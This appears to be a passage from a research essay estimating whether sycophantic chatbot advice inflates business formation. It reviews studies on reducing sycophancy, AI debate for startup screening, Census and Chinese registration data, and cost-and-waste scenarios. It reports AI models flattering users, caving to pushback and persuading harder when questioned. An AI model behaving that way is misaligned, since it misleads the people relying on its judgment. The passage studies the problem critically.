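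Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. Scores rose further when the user expressed a belief, and were highest when the user said they were "convinced". A founder who writes "I'm convinced this street needs a bicycle café" can expect more agreement than one who asks "Does this street need a bicycle café?"

Dubois and colleagues also tested ways of correcting a statement after the user has written it. The table shows how much each method lowered sycophancy, in the units of their statistical model.

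| Method | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 0.62 |
| Telling the model to turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 0.97 |
| Having a separate model write the question, so that the answering model sees only that | 1.68 |

The last method probably works best because it keeps the user's opinion out of the answering model's prompt. The founder could copy it by asking a chatbot to rewrite her plan as neutral questions, then pasting them into a new conversation with the chatbot's memory turned off.

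The results may not carry over fully to business plans. The questions covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and each conversation lasted a single turn. The graders measured agreement and flattery, so a reply could score zero on both and still be wrong. Some questions are also leading. In an example from Lu and colleagues, an entrepreneur asks why an app "will" succeed, which invites the AI to list reasons for success. "Will it succeed?" is better, but asking about failure as well is safer, because Cho and Koshiyama found that models tend to overstate whichever outcome the question mentions.

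### Arguing both sides

Another approach is to make AI programs argue with one another. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects facts about a startup and writes arguments for and against investing. One program criticises each argument, another scores it, and a third rewrites it. After two rounds, the system keeps the four best arguments on each side and compares their total scores.

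Bae and colleagues tried the debate system on 259 startups that investors had considered in 2021, 25 percent of which later raised another major round of funding. They tuned the system on half of the startups and tested it on the other half, where its ranking scored 0.24. A random ranking would score about 0.25, so the debate did not clearly help tell the successes from the failures.

The paper concludes that the system matched the precision of human investors, but those investors backed only six of the 259 startups, and two of those six succeeded. Six investments are too few to show how good the investors were, let alone whether the system is equally good.

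The arguments' quality scores rose with each round of debate, but accuracy on the half of the data used for tuning peaked after two rounds and then fell. An AI can therefore produce more convincing objections without getting better at predicting which companies will succeed. The same could happen with a chatbot that a founder has told to be "brutally honest".

Suppose a model gives three café plans a 45, 55 and 65 percent chance of success under a friendly prompt, and 15, 25 and 35 percent under a harsh one. The plans rank in the same order, so the founders learn nothing new about which one to drop. If the true chances were 25, 35 and 45 percent, the harsh prompt would also wrongly discourage the first founder. Neither Dubois and colleagues nor Bae and colleagues tested a "brutal" prompt, but telling a model not to flatter had a modest effect, which suggests that a model's tone is easier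 to change than its judgment.

A founder can test whether a harsh prompt produces useful criticism of her plan by using the same prompt on the original plan of a local café that has prospered for ten years, with the café's name removed. If the AI criticizes that plan as harshly as hers, and for the same reasons, the prompt has only made the wording harsher.

An AI that forecasts poorly can still raise a good objection. If it says that students leave town in June, our founder can check whether that is true and how it would affect her sales. She should treat the AI's objections as a list of things to check and give less weight to its forecast of her overall chances.

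Arguing with the AI may be less productive, because the founder learns more about how the chatbot handles disagreement than about her café. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which an AI tried harder to persuade professionals when they questioned its output. Anthropic's data on pushback suggest that other chatbots give in.

### Base rates and stopping rules

Asking for a base rate gives the AI less opportunity to please the user. For example, the answer to "How many cafés that opened in this town in 2021 are still trading, and what is your source?" doesn't depend on what our founder hopes. In OptimismBench, the tilt disappeared when the question included the base rate, although answering those questions required little more than repeating it.

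A stopping rule is a result, chosen in advance, that would make the founder quit. Before the stall opens, she could ask for a target for average takings by the end of August, below which she shouldn't sign the lease. The AI should also estimate how often cafés that later failed would have reached that target, since a target that most failures can reach is no use. Founders in the trials by Camuffo and colleagues learned to test their ideas in a similar way, and more of them dropped their projects, but they had instructors and weeks of practice. Nobody appears to have tested whether a rule written with a chatbot has the same effect.

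The chatbot may also be a bad choice to enforce the rule, because in September the founder can open a new conversation, leave out the target and describe the summer as a promising start. She can't start over as easily with her brother-in-law, so it would be sensible to give him a copy of the rule.

### Cheaper entry and more ventures

AI lowers the cost of starting a business, which also limits how much a founder can lose. Cao and Bhatia (2025) note in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that lower costs can make previously unviable ideas worth pursuing. If AI reduced the cost of a venture from $100,000 to $60,000, and success still returned $500,000, the minimum chance of success that justifies entry would fall from 20 to 12 percent. If there were 2,000 possible projects for each percentage point in that range, 16,000 more ventures would be worth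 starting, with a total expected gain of $320 million.

But lower costs do little to reduce the waste from overconfidence. The table applies the threshold model to founders who overestimate their chances by 5 percentage points.

| Cost of a venture | Entry threshold | True chances of those who enter by mistake | Number | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20% | 15 to 20% | 10,000 | $12,500 | $125 million |
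| $60,000 | 12% | 7 to 12% | 10,000 | $12,500 | $125 million |
| $10,000 | 2% | 0 to 2% | 4,000 | $5,000 | $20 million |

When a venture costs $60,000, each failure loses less money, but the founders who enter by mistake have worse ideas, so the total loss stays the same. The loss falls only when a venture is so cheap that almost any idea is worth trying. If weak ideas are more common than good ones, cheaper entry could increase the loss. For example, if there were twice as many projects per point at the lower threshold, the loss in the middle row would be $250 million.

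Much of the new market entry seems to involve little commitment. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) describes much of the growth in solo launches after ChatGPT's release as experimental. These founders may each lose a few weekends, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out whether anyone wants the product.

Cheap ventures can also last too long, because nothing forces the founder to decide whether to close. If the café failed, rent would use up our founder's savings within months. An online shop that costs $40 a month could survive for years. If she spent ten hours a week on it, at $20 an hour, she would put in more than $10,000 worth of time a year. An agreeable chatbot could help keep such a shop going.

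The available evidence, at least for software, suggests that founders abandon products early more than they persist stubbornly. Lu and colleagues report that the share of solo launches with no updates within 12 months rose after ChatGPT arrived. But some of those founders may have moved on to another weak idea, which counting updates to one product would miss.

### Adding to human advice or replacing it

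AI criticism saves the most when the founder would otherwise have had no critic. If it replaces a good human critic, its value is only how much better it is than that person's criticism, and it may be worse. The Kenyan trial can't settle which situation is more common. Its control group had guides that people rarely used, so it compared the AI mentor with very little help, and its published results don't show whether owners who had the mentor talked less to friends or other traders.

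The rise in solo founders is the strongest hint that AI advice is replacing advice from people. Lu and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found an especially large rise in product categories that had usually relied on teams. A cofounder has savings at stake, and so has a good reason to object to a bad plan. Someone who uses AI to do a cofounder's work may lose that objection without noticing. But Cao and Bhatia found larger increases in new ventures among founders without managerial experience, and some of them might never have found a cofounder, so AI advice would add to the advice they had.

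A survey cited by Lu and colleagues offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Employees who used AI more tended to see their relationships at work as less useful and to help colleagues less. But people with unhelpful colleagues may turn to AI more often, and the survey didn't study founders. Educate!, by contrast, adds its AI coach to a bootcamp, so organisations can deliberately use AI to extend human support.

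AI advice could replace some human criticism without making founders worse off overall. The guess in the section on criticism was that one in ten people who ask a chatbot loses good human criticism, which would have made that person about 5 percentage points more likely to stop. The AI's objections would offset this loss if they made each of the other nine about 0.6 points more likely to drop a bad plan. That is about a ninth of the effect of a good human critic, and it assumes that the objections stop bad plans and not good ones.

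This evidence gives no reason to change the guess of one in ten. A trial could measure the figure directly by giving some founders an AI adviser and asking every founder in the trial each month whom else they had consulted.

### A value for the savings

The payoffs in this table come from the café example, but the hours and shares are guesses, because nobody has measured them for founders.

| Saving per person who asks | Low | Middle | High |
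|---|---|---|---|
| Research time, at $25 an hour | $0 | $100 (4 hours) | $500 (20 hours) |
| A test that the founder would have skipped, worth $44,000 | $0 | $110 (1 founder in 400) | $440 (1 in 100) |
| An objection that stops a weak venture, worth $30,000 | $0 | $75 (1 in 400) | $300 (1 in 100) |
| Total | $0 | $285 | $1,240 |

A reasonable range for S is therefore $0 to $1,200 for each person who asks, with $300 as a middle value.

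The estimate depends far more on the shares than on the hours. If AI led one founder in 50 to run a good test and act on the result, that alone would be worth $880 per person who asks. The savings could also be negative. The weaker half of the Kenyan owners earned less with an AI mentor than without one, and founders with poor judgment may pick the wrong suggestion most often. An unnecessary test or a mistaken objection would also reduce the savings for a founder whose plan is already sound.

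## What business formation data show since ChatGPT

More Americans are applying to start businesses than before ChatGPT. Flattering AI advice could be part of the reason, but several harmless causes would produce the same rise, and many of the applications will never lead to a business.

### What the Census Bureau counts

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* counts applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), after removing those for trusts, estates and a few other purposes. For October 2026, the Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* gives a seasonally adjusted total of 501,609 business applications. The Bureau projects that these will lead to 27,867 new employers within four quarters, or about one for every 18 applications.

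The Bureau calls a business an employer once it owes payroll tax. To make the projection, it uses the answers on each application to estimate the probability that the business will become an employer, then adds up the probabilities. If 100 applications each had a 20 percent chance and 400 each had a 2 percent chance, it would project 28 employers.

People can apply for an employer identification number without investing in a new business. Our café owner could apply because she needs the number to open a business bank account, and then never sign the lease. Someone who buys an existing café or changes its legal form may also apply.

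A business without employees has not necessarily failed, either. Our founder won't count as an employer if she runs the café alone, even if it does well, but she will if she hires a barista in March and closes in August. Some owners also take more than a year to hire. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) projected that the business applications filed in April 2026 would lead to 28,479 employers within four quarters and 38,954 within eight.

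### Most of the rise came before ChatGPT

New business applications averaged 292,344 a month in 2018 and 2019, according to *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026). They already averaged about 422,000 a month from April to August 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, according to the Federal Reserve data series *Business Applications* (FRED). So about three-fifths of the increase between 2018–19 and October 2026 had happened before ChatGPT was available.

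The table shows yearly applications from FRED alongside yearly totals of the monthly figures in FRED's *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters*. The first row uses Duprey's average.

| Year | Applications | Projected employers | Projected employers as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 average | 3.51 million | 263,000 | 7.5% |
| 2021 | 5.41 million | 333,000 | 6.2% |
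| 2022 | 5.08 million | 319,000 | 6.3% |
| 2023 | 5.48 million | 329,000 | 6.0% |
| 2024 | 5.21 million | 320,000 | 6.1% |
| 2025 | 5.62 million | 349,000 | 6.2% |

The share of business applications expected to produce an employer fell during the pandemic and then barely changed through 2025. If chatbots had led many people to file for businesses that would never hire anyone, the share should have kept falling. The projected number of employers in 2025 was only about 1 percent above the 2006 total of 345,000.

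The share looks lower in 2026, at between 5.2 and 5.7 percent in the April, July and October releases. In July, applications rose 8.1 percent from the month before while projected employers rose 0.7 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026). But the Bureau revised its data in February 2026, after FRED recorded the figures in the table, so some of the drop may come from the revision.

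Fewer applicants now say they plan to pay wages. The U.S. Census Bureau (2021) counted 52,277 such applicants in October 2021, and Duprey reports 34,131 for October 2026, about a third fewer. The comparison is rough because it uses the figures as first published and the Bureau has since changed some definitions. Still, it suggests that the recent growth is mostly in businesses with no plans to hire.

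### Solo launches on Product Hunt

Kim and colleagues studied a narrower kind of entry, using 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025 on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new software and other digital products. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023 and were nearly double the 2022 level by 2025. Launches by one person grew nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams.

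That comparison uses teams to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, although teams use AI too. It can also exaggerate the number of new products. Suppose that without AI, solo founders and teams would each launch 100 products. If AI lets the members of ten two-person teams each launch a product alone instead, there are 120 solo launches and 90 team launches. Solo launches then exceed team launches by a third, but the total has risen by only ten products.

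Teams' share of the ten highest-ranked products each day rose from 50 to 53 percent. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI helps people enter but doesn't replace a team in making the best products. But the rankings can't show whether solo products became worse, because there are only ten places a day. If launches doubled and quality stayed the same, the average product's chance of reaching the top ten would still halve.

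The study also measured how many founders posted an update within 12 months. Among solo launches, the share with no update rose from 95.1 to 97 percent, which means the number of products that got an update fell from 49 to 30 per 1,000. If solo launches doubled, however, 60 products would get updates for every 49 that did before, so more products would last even though each launch was less likely to.

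This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring persistence, but it isn't a closure rate, because a product without an update may still work and have customers.

### Industries that use AI more

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, scored American industries by how much of their work people do with AI. They matched the tasks that users brought to Anthropic's Claude in December 2024 to occupations, then scored each industry by its mix of occupations. Software scored high and mining scored low. They compared industries above and below the median score, before and after generative AI became widely available in late 2022.

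In a commercial database of firms covering 2020 to 2024, the number of new firms grew over 20 percent more in the high-scoring industries. In the Census applications, the difference was 3.8 percent. A smaller difference is unsurprising there, because the Census data divide the economy into about 20 broad sectors, which mix industries that use AI heavily with others that hardly use it. But the gap is a good reason not to apply the 20 percent figure to all new businesses.

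Both numbers are also relative. If software and another industry each had 100 new firms a year, and AI led ten founders to choose software over the other industry, software would have 110 and the other industry 90. Software would be 22 percent ahead, but the total number of new firms would be the same.

Several findings suggest that AI created real opportunities. Among startups founded since 2023 that Bena and colleagues could classify, 42.8 percent sold products that depend on generative AI. Employment in firms up to about a year old rose 7.4 percent more in the high-scoring industries, even though the typical new firm was smaller. Founders in those industries were no more likely than before to have left a shrinking employer, and their previous pay hadn't fallen relative to other founders'. This makes it less likely that most of them had lost their jobs.

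None of this evidence shows whether the founders were overconfident. A well-paid programmer can overestimate demand for her app as easily as a badly paid one. Bena and colleagues could match founders' career histories for only about a third of the startups, and they report no survival rates.

Crowding is also a risk. About 95 percent of the startups selling AI products relied meaningfully on other companies' models, so a rival can often buy the same technology. Trabelsi and colleagues found that AI appears in nearly every list of startup ideas that chatbots suggest, so chatbots may add to the crowding.

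The design also has trouble separating the effect of AI advice from the effect of using AI to do the work, because industries where people use AI for more of their work are probably also those where founders ask it for more advice. A programmer may use the same chatbot to write her code and to judge her business plan. If new firms increase most in software, either use could be the cause.

### Registrations in China

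Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used records of more than 12 million Chinese firms registered from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 areas of about five square kilometres and identified the 10,183 where someone had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019. They expected people in these areas to know how to use the new tools sooner. Comparing areas within the same city removes the effects of citywide policies and economic conditions.

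After ChatGPT's release, areas with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Across all 10,183 areas, that is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0 percent of new firms nationally. All the growth came from small firms, while registrations of large ones fell. Areas with other kinds of patents showed no such increase, so the result is less likely to reflect innovation in general.

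The 6.0 percent estimate still depends on two assumptions: that AI patents mark the places that AI affected, and that firms weren't just registering in one district instead of another. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of AI as "Co-founder"*, doubts both assumptions. A shopkeeper can use a chatbot to write advertisements whether or not anyone nearby has patented an image classifier. The increase was largest in retail, and there was no clear increase in software. Many Chinese firms also register at an address where they don't operate, sometimes one that hundreds of firms share.

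ChatGPT's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes in China around the same time. China ended its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government extended a tax break for small firms. Each of these could have affected districts with many technology companies more than their neighbours.

Even the shift towards small firms is uncertain. Cai and colleagues defined a small firm by its registered capital, the amount its owners promise to invest but may not have paid. In slides also titled *AI as "Co-founder"*, Chen (2026) roughly calculated that new registered capital fell by about 30 percent, and asked whether small, marginal ventures were replacing ambitious ones. Because the capital is only promised, the fall doesn't measure lost investment.

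Yang's first alternative explanation is that hype made inexperienced founders overconfident. That is close to the subject here, but hype differs from flattery because someone who reads that AI makes business easy may register a firm without ever asking a chatbot about her idea.

### Five explanations for more entry

The studies and the Census figures are consistent with at least five explanations, and more than one may be true. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were true. These predictions come mainly from the threshold model and are not findings.

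| Explanation | Survival | Spending before exit | Founders' forecasts | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Falls | Falls | Fall along with the true odds | Grows where AI cuts costs most |
| New opportunities | Steady or higher at first | Varies with the product | Stay about as accurate | Grows in new markets |
| Weak hiring | Falls, especially once jobs return | Usually low | Stay about as accurate | Grows in trades that are cheap to enter |
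| Changes in registration | Many registered firms never trade | Close to zero | No change | No real change |
| Inflated confidence | Falls | Stays high, or rises if praise delays quitting | Exceed results by more than before | Grows even in full markets |

Lower costs are the explanation with the most support. Duprey notes that AI can now draft work that founders used to buy from developers, copywriters and agencies. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, existing startups with work that AI could do cut staff, became more productive and grew faster. Investors also moved towards smaller, more frequent investments, which helped more firms start. The brief solo launches on Product Hunt also fit this explanation.

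Weak hiring probably explains some of the growth in side businesses. Unemployment was only 4.1 percent in October 2026, but a University of Michigan index of consumer confidence had dropped from 53.6 to 48.0 in a year. Duprey suggests worried employees are building a second income. A poor job market also lowers the wages a founder gives up, so a venture with worse odds can still be sensible.

The U.S. Census Bureau noticed a spike in applications from corporations selling online. Few such applicants had ever become employers, and in February 2026 the bureau stopped counting them among the applications most likely to lead to jobs. The bureau also warns that an IRS shutdown of online applications from 30 December 2025 to 5 January 2026 affected the December figures.

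The most important evidence on inflated confidence is missing. None of the three studies of entry compares founders' forecasts with their results or reports how much they spent before closing. Yang called for survival figures one to two years after registration, and Chen called for figures on survival and growth. Firms that opened in early 2023 are now more than three years old, so researchers should be able to produce these figures. However, no 2026 study appears to have compared closures among founders who took AI advice and those who didn't.

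### Why entry and failure rates can't settle it

Suppose there are 2,000 possible ventures for each percentage point in the chance of success, up to 40 percent. Each costs $100,000 and returns $500,000 if it succeeds. Founders who judge their odds correctly start whenever the chance is at least 20 percent.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost to $75,000, which lowers the entry threshold to 15 percent. Or suppose the cost stays the same but flattery makes every founder overestimate their chance of success by 5 points. In both cases, everyone with a true chance of at least 15 percent starts a business.

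| | Before AI | AI cuts costs | AI flatters founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventures started | 40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Success rate | 30% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Founders' average forecast | 30% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Spending per venture | $100,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Result of the 10,000 added ventures | – | $125 million gain | $125 million loss |

A researcher with a perfect register of firms would see only the top two rows, which have the same values in the last two columns. In both cases, entry rises by a quarter, the success rate falls, and the number of successes rises from 12,000 to 13,750. Someone worried about flattery could cite the lower success rate, and someone selling AI the extra successes, but neither figure would show what caused the change.

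Comparing founders' forecasts with their results would help distinguish the effect of flattery from that of lower costs. A statistical agency could ask new applicants how likely they are to still be trading in two years, then check how many are. If AI had only cut costs, forecasts and survival rates would fall together. Flattery would widen the gap between them. Because founders may have been overconfident already, the agency would need to compare these answers with those from before AI or from similar founders who didn't use it.

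Spending is a useful but weaker second check. Flattered founders would tend to spend more before quitting than founders who saw the venture as a cheap test. But AI can cut founders' costs while flattering them, and an overconfident founder with a $500 website may still lose very little.

Researchers could also separate the effects of using AI for work from those of using it for advice. They could give all founders in a study the same AI tools for coding and marketing, but randomly assign some of them a less flattering adviser. If the less flattering adviser reduced entry, mostly by preventing bad ventures, cheaper production couldn't explain the difference, since both groups would have the same tools.

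OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update would not work as a natural experiment in the national figures because its effect would be too small to detect. If 1.2 million prospective founders use ChatGPT in a month, each on a single day, about 160,000 would have used it over four days. If the extra flattery led 2 percent of them to apply for a tax number, that would add 3,200 applications, probably spread over several months. Between September and October 2026, applications fell by about 32,000. The Census Bureau also publishes weekly figures, but warns that holidays and other seasonal effects make them fluctuate.

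### A limit for the forecast

These data can't measure the effect of flattery, but they set a rough upper limit on it. Applications in October 2026 were about 79,000 a month above their mid-2022 level. Projected employers were 1,300 to 2,500 a month above their 2022 average, depending on whether the comparison uses October 2026 or all of 2025. The limit assumes that flattery caused the entire increase. There are four other possible explanations, so its share is probably much smaller and could be zero.

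The number of added employers better indicates how many ventures involve as much money as our founder's café than the number of applications does, although a few people without staff also risk their savings. Multiplying 79,000 applications by the café's $30,000 expected loss would give almost $2.4 billion a month, which is too high because not everyone who applies for a tax number signs a lease.

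The limit could be too low if applications would otherwise have fallen back after the pandemic. If they would have fallen to 350,000 a month, for example, AI and the other causes would have added about 150,000. The projected number of employers could also be wrong if AI lets founders manage with fewer staff than earlier founders who gave the same answers on the form. The limit also leaves out losses from failing businesses that stay open because of flattering advice.

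## Estimating the added entry and waste

This estimate uses a hypothetical group of 100,000 Americans who each have a specific business idea but haven't yet put money into it. To keep the arithmetic simple, every plan resembles our founder's café. It costs $100,000 and returns $500,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it needs a 20 percent chance of success to be worth starting. With middle values for the other assumptions, AI advice leads 320 of these people to open ventures they should have dropped and stops 163 others from opening. The group ends up $2.1 million better off, or only $21 per person, and small changes in the assumptions turn that gain into a loss.

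### The inputs

The table gives the values for three scenarios. "Borrowed" means that researchers measured something similar in another setting, and "assumed" means that nobody appears to have measured it.

| Input | Waste falls | Effects roughly cancel | Waste rises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders who ask AI about the decision | 40% | 40% | 40% | Borrowed |
| Slant of the advice (points) | 5 | 10 | 15 | Borrowed |
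| Fraction of the slant they absorb | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Borrowed |
| Belief shift (points) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Product of the two rows above |
| Existing overconfidence (points) | 5 | 5 | 5 | Assumed |
| Founders near the threshold, as a percentage of those who ask, per point of belief | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Assumed, from a simulation |
| Cost and payoff of a venture | $100,000 and $500,000 | Same | Same | Assumed |
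| People who lose good criticism by asking AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | Assumed |
| Rise in their chance of going ahead (points) | 2 | 5 | 5 | Measured, mostly after founders had begun |
| Research time saved per person | $200 | $100 | $50 | Assumed |
| People whom AI leads to run a good test | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| People whom an AI objection stops | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |

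The first row uses 40 percent, a little below the 45 percent of new owners who used AI to develop ideas according to Terrazas, because some of those owners probably never asked whether the idea was good. A larger share of aspiring founders, 65 percent, plan to use AI for any part of a launch, according to Intuit QuickBooks' *65% of aspiring US entrepreneurs plan to use AI* (2026).

The fraction that founders absorb could be well above 0.2. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. An AI that was wrong every time persuaded people in 48 percent of cases if they never learned the correct answers, and in 21 percent if they learned them after each conversation. Our founder is like the people who never learned the answers,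 because she won't find out whether the praise was right until the café has been open for months.

However, that AI was trying to persuade, and the questions were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47 percent of them right. Most participants knew little that could counter a confident argument, and they had nothing to lose by accepting it. The result is best treated as an upper bound on how much an ordinary chatbot would sway someone who has spent years thinking about opening a café.

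### How overconfident founders already are

Researchers have measured founders' overconfidence, but about outcomes other than profit. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation*, a Census Bureau working paper, links 17 million US business applications to their later outcomes. Applicants overestimated how many people they would employ, mainly because many expected to become employers and never did. Those who expected to become employers and did so typically underestimated how many people they would employ.

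Nesta's *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* cites a study by Gavin Cassar in which 81 percent of founders expected their venture to start operating and 48 percent managed it. That 33-point gap can't be the model's figure for existing overconfidence. With an entry threshold of 20 percent, founders who overestimated their chances by 33 points would all start, even those with no chance, so flattery couldn't add any entrants. Founders who expected to open and didn't may also have lost very little, and some may have dropped the plan for good reasons.

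The 5 points in the table are therefore an assumption, and 33 is a reason to suspect that it is too low. In *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival*, Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen found that American and Finnish founders were too optimistic on average and that their forecasts were barely useful for predicting which ventures would survive.

### Two numbers that aren't belief shifts

OptimismBench scores measure only how consistent a model's answers about invented scenarios are. No founders took part, so GPT-5.4's score of 10 can't be treated as a 10-point shift in founders' beliefs. Cho and Koshiyama attribute about 35 percent of the variation in scores to the model and 24 percent to the scenario, so a model's average is a poor guide to how it will judge a particular café. In the table, the scores are only weak evidence of the slant, and founders' beliefs shift by a small part of that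 slant.

The effect that Conlon and Schwardmann found, 0.22 standard deviations, can't be validly converted into a change in founders' estimates of their chances. The experiment measured choices instead of beliefs, and a narrower gap between eager and hesitant people doesn't show whether founders as a whole would become more hopeful. Even if the conversion were valid, the result would depend on how much founders' estimates vary. It would be about 2 percentage points if the estimates had a standard deviation of 10 points, and nearly 7 if the standard deviation were 30.

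The table's fraction absorbed is based on the share of the gap that closed, so it avoids the problem of units. Applying it to founders still requires assuming that they give advice about as much weight as the participants did.

### Three scenarios

In the middle scenario, 40,000 people ask an AI for advice. The advice raises their estimates of their chance of success by 1 percentage point, which leads 0.3 percent of them, or 120 people, to start a venture. These entrants were already overconfident by 5 points, so their true chance of success is between 14 and 15 percent, and they lose an average of $27,500 each.

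Another 4,000 people lose good criticism, and 5 percent of those, or 200, go ahead with plans they would have dropped. These plans have a 14 percent chance of success, like the weak café in earlier examples, and lose $30,000 each. The total expected loss is $9.3 million.

Against that, AI leads 100 founders with equally weak plans to run a test, such as a market stall, before committing, and 63 of them never open. An objection from the AI stops another 100 founders. At the values worked out earlier, the tests save $4.4 million and the objections save $3 million. Four hours of research time for each person adds $4 million.

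| Result per 100,000 prospective founders | Waste falls | Effects roughly cancel | Waste rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventures added by the belief shift | 40 | 120 | 600 |
| Ventures added by lost criticism | 80 | 200 | 400 |
| Ventures prevented by tests and objections | 326 | 163 | 65 |
| Net change in ventures | −206 | +157 | +935 |
| Net change in money committed | −$19.6 million | +$16.2 million | +$93.7 million |
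| Expected loss on added ventures | $3.5 million | $9.3 million | $31.5 million |
| Savings from AI advice | $22.8 million | $11.4 million | $5.0 million |
| Overall | $19 million saved | $2.1 million saved | $27 million wasted |

Founders commit $16.2 million more in the middle scenario and still come out slightly ahead, but only if their time is counted. If four free hours are worth nothing to them, the savings fall to $7.4 million and the founders lose $1.9 million.

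In two of the three scenarios, lost criticism adds more ventures than the belief shift. This route gets much less attention than flattery.

Business formation figures provide a rough check on the worst scenario. OpenAI's count implies that about 1.2 million prospective founders use ChatGPT in a month. If 40 percent of them asked for a verdict, the third column would imply about 11,200 extra ventures. Projected employers have increased by 1,300 to 2,500 a month since 2022, or roughly 16,000 to 30,000 a year. If the same 1.2 million people stayed in the pool for a year, flattery and lost criticism would therefore account for between a third and three-quarters of the whole increase. That share is possible but high, given the many other causes. If the pool turned over every few months, the scenario would imply more extra ventures than the whole increase, unless many of the new owners worked without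 staff.

### What could reverse the result

The next table starts from the middle scenario and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Overall at the low end | Overall at the high end | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders who ask AI | 20 to 65% | $1.1 million saved | $3.4 million saved | Never |
| Belief shift (points) | 0 to 8 | $5.4 million saved | $37.8 million wasted | 1.6 |
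| Rise in entry per point of belief | 0.1 to 1 | $4.3 million saved | $5.6 million wasted | 0.5 |
| Existing overconfidence (points) | 0 to 10 | $6.9 million saved | $2.7 million wasted | 7 |
| Lost criticism, averaged over everyone who asks (points) | 0.2 to 1 | $5.7 million saved | $3.9 million wasted | 0.7 |
| Cost of a venture, with the payoff and the cost of a test in proportion | $50,000 to $200,000 | $3.1 million saved | $0.2 million saved | $210,000 |
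| Savings per person who asks | $0 to $1,240 | $9.3 million wasted | $40.3 million saved | $230 |

Five of the seven inputs can each reverse the sign of the estimated net effect when varied within their ranges. A belief shift of 1.6 points instead of 1 is enough to reverse it, and no existing experiment could distinguish those two values for founders. The number of people who ask AI for advice scales the benefits and losses equally, so better counts of AI use would improve the estimate of the effect's size but not show whether AI advice helps.

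Existing overconfidence matters less than the threshold model alone implies. When founders are more overconfident, each added venture loses more, but each venture that an AI objection prevents would also have lost more, so the added and avoided losses partly offset each other.

The calculation also leaves out owners who are already trading. Suppose another 40,000 of them ask an AI whether to carry on, and flattery persuades 1 percent, an invented figure, to keep a failing business open for three more months at $4,000 a month. That would cost $4.8 million, enough on its own to turn the middle scenario into a loss. The calculation also omits crowding and the rare cases in which someone loses everything after months of conversation, both of which would add to the waste. Finally, it omits gains and losses to customers and competitors, whose net effect could be positive or negative.

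### How likely each scenario is

The following probabilities are judgments rather than outputs of the model. Someone who has read the same evidence could reasonably put each 15 percentage points higher or lower.

A result close to the middle scenario seems most likely, at about 40 percent. The estimated chance that AI advice clearly reduces waste is 35 percent, and the chance that it clearly increases waste is 25 percent. Savings are rated more likely than added waste mainly because Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot drew people away from their initial leaning. Very few good tests are also needed to offset the waste from a lot of mild flattery. The chance of added waste stays at 25 percent because the chats in their study lasted three minutes and most of the savings are guesses.

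Weighted by these probabilities, the three scenarios average to a saving of about $1 million per 100,000 founders, which is too close to zero to be meaningful. The bad scenario is less likely than the good one, but its loss is larger than the good scenario's saving.

There is a much higher chance, perhaps 85 percent, that flattery and the loss of criticism cause at least some founders to open ventures they would otherwise have dropped. This claim is weaker because it doesn't account for the people the AI helped.

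### Which founders and markets face the most risk

The café's costs apply to only a minority of the people who ask AI for advice. Wadman found that only 9 percent of prospective founders using ChatGPT were planning a food or hospitality venue, while 27 percent were planning retail or online shops, 20 percent professional and agency services, and 18 percent home or trade services. If the food and hospitality founders each need $100,000 and everyone else needs $10,000, with payoffs and test costs scaled in proportion, the expected loss in the middle scenario falls from $9.3 million to $1.7 million. The food and hospitality founders would bear about half of that $1.7 million.

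The riskiest markets are therefore those that look easy to enter but require money that founders can't recover, such as cafés, restaurants and shops with a long lease. Online shops are much less risky for their owners. Their founders are more likely to face crowded markets, particularly if the AI proposed the idea, but many would lose spare time rather than savings if the business failed.

The risk should be highest for founders who are undecided, have little experience and have nobody else to ask. Cai and colleagues conclude that AI makes it easier to start a firm without entrepreneurial experience, which may bring in people who are less able to spot bad advice. The weaker half of the Kenyan owners seem to have had trouble choosing among an AI's suggestions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy thinking problems through were the best at resisting a persuasive AI.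 Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success at persuading people.

How founders raise money may matter as well. Terrazas found that in 2025 personal savings were the most common source of start-up finance, and 8 percent of new businesses used loans from family and friends, down from 15 percent in 2023. A brother-in-law who is lending a founder $20,000 has a strong reason to ask about January sales, which he may not do if he isn't lending anything. The fall could have other causes, including easier access to outside investors, but it makes one ordinary occasion for criticism less common.

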